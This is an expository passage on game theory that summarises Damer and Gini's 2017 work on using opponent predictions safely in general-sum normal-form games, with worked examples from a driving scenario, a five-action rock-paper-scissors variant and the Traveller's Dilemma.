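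The limit can also fail to rule out any strategy. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes an opponent with a "punishing move" that harms the agent equally whatever the agent does. If another driver could swerve into the car whether it merged or waited, both actions would have a worst loss of 100. Every strategy would be within the budget, so the car would play the best response to its model, however unreliable the model was.

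When the players' interests partly coincide, the result an agent gets from restricted Nash response depends on which equilibrium of the modified game the players reach. Damer and Gini found that giving more weight to the prediction can then make the agent do worse, even when the prediction is right.

They propose judging each strategy by how it does against an opponent that pursues its own interests and against one that tries to cause harm. Their agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise does what is best for itself. The agent also rejects any strategy whose worst result is more than a set amount below the best result the agent can guarantee.

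They illustrate this with a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of actions give both players a bonus and others give both a penalty. The agent predicts that its opponent will play rock. If w is below 0.6, the agent mixes two actions and earns 0.7 on average against either rock or a self-interested opponent. If w is above 0.6 and the risk limit is loose enough, it always plays the best response to rock. It then earns 1.5 if the prediction is right, but loses 0.5 against a self-interested opponent and 1.5 against a hostile one.

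In simulations, the agent needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a self-interested opponent. It was slow to react to an opponent who behaved predictably for 50 rounds and then began to exploit what it had learned. The good results of those rounds had raised both the agent's confidence in its prediction and the amount it was willing to risk. Damer and Gini have no performance guarantee for the way their agent learns w.

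The agent can still limit its loss relative to the best result it can guarantee, but that result may be far below what cooperation would bring. In one version of the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the lower player gets 1 more and the other gets 1 less. A player can guarantee only 1, but two players who both name 10 receive 10 each.
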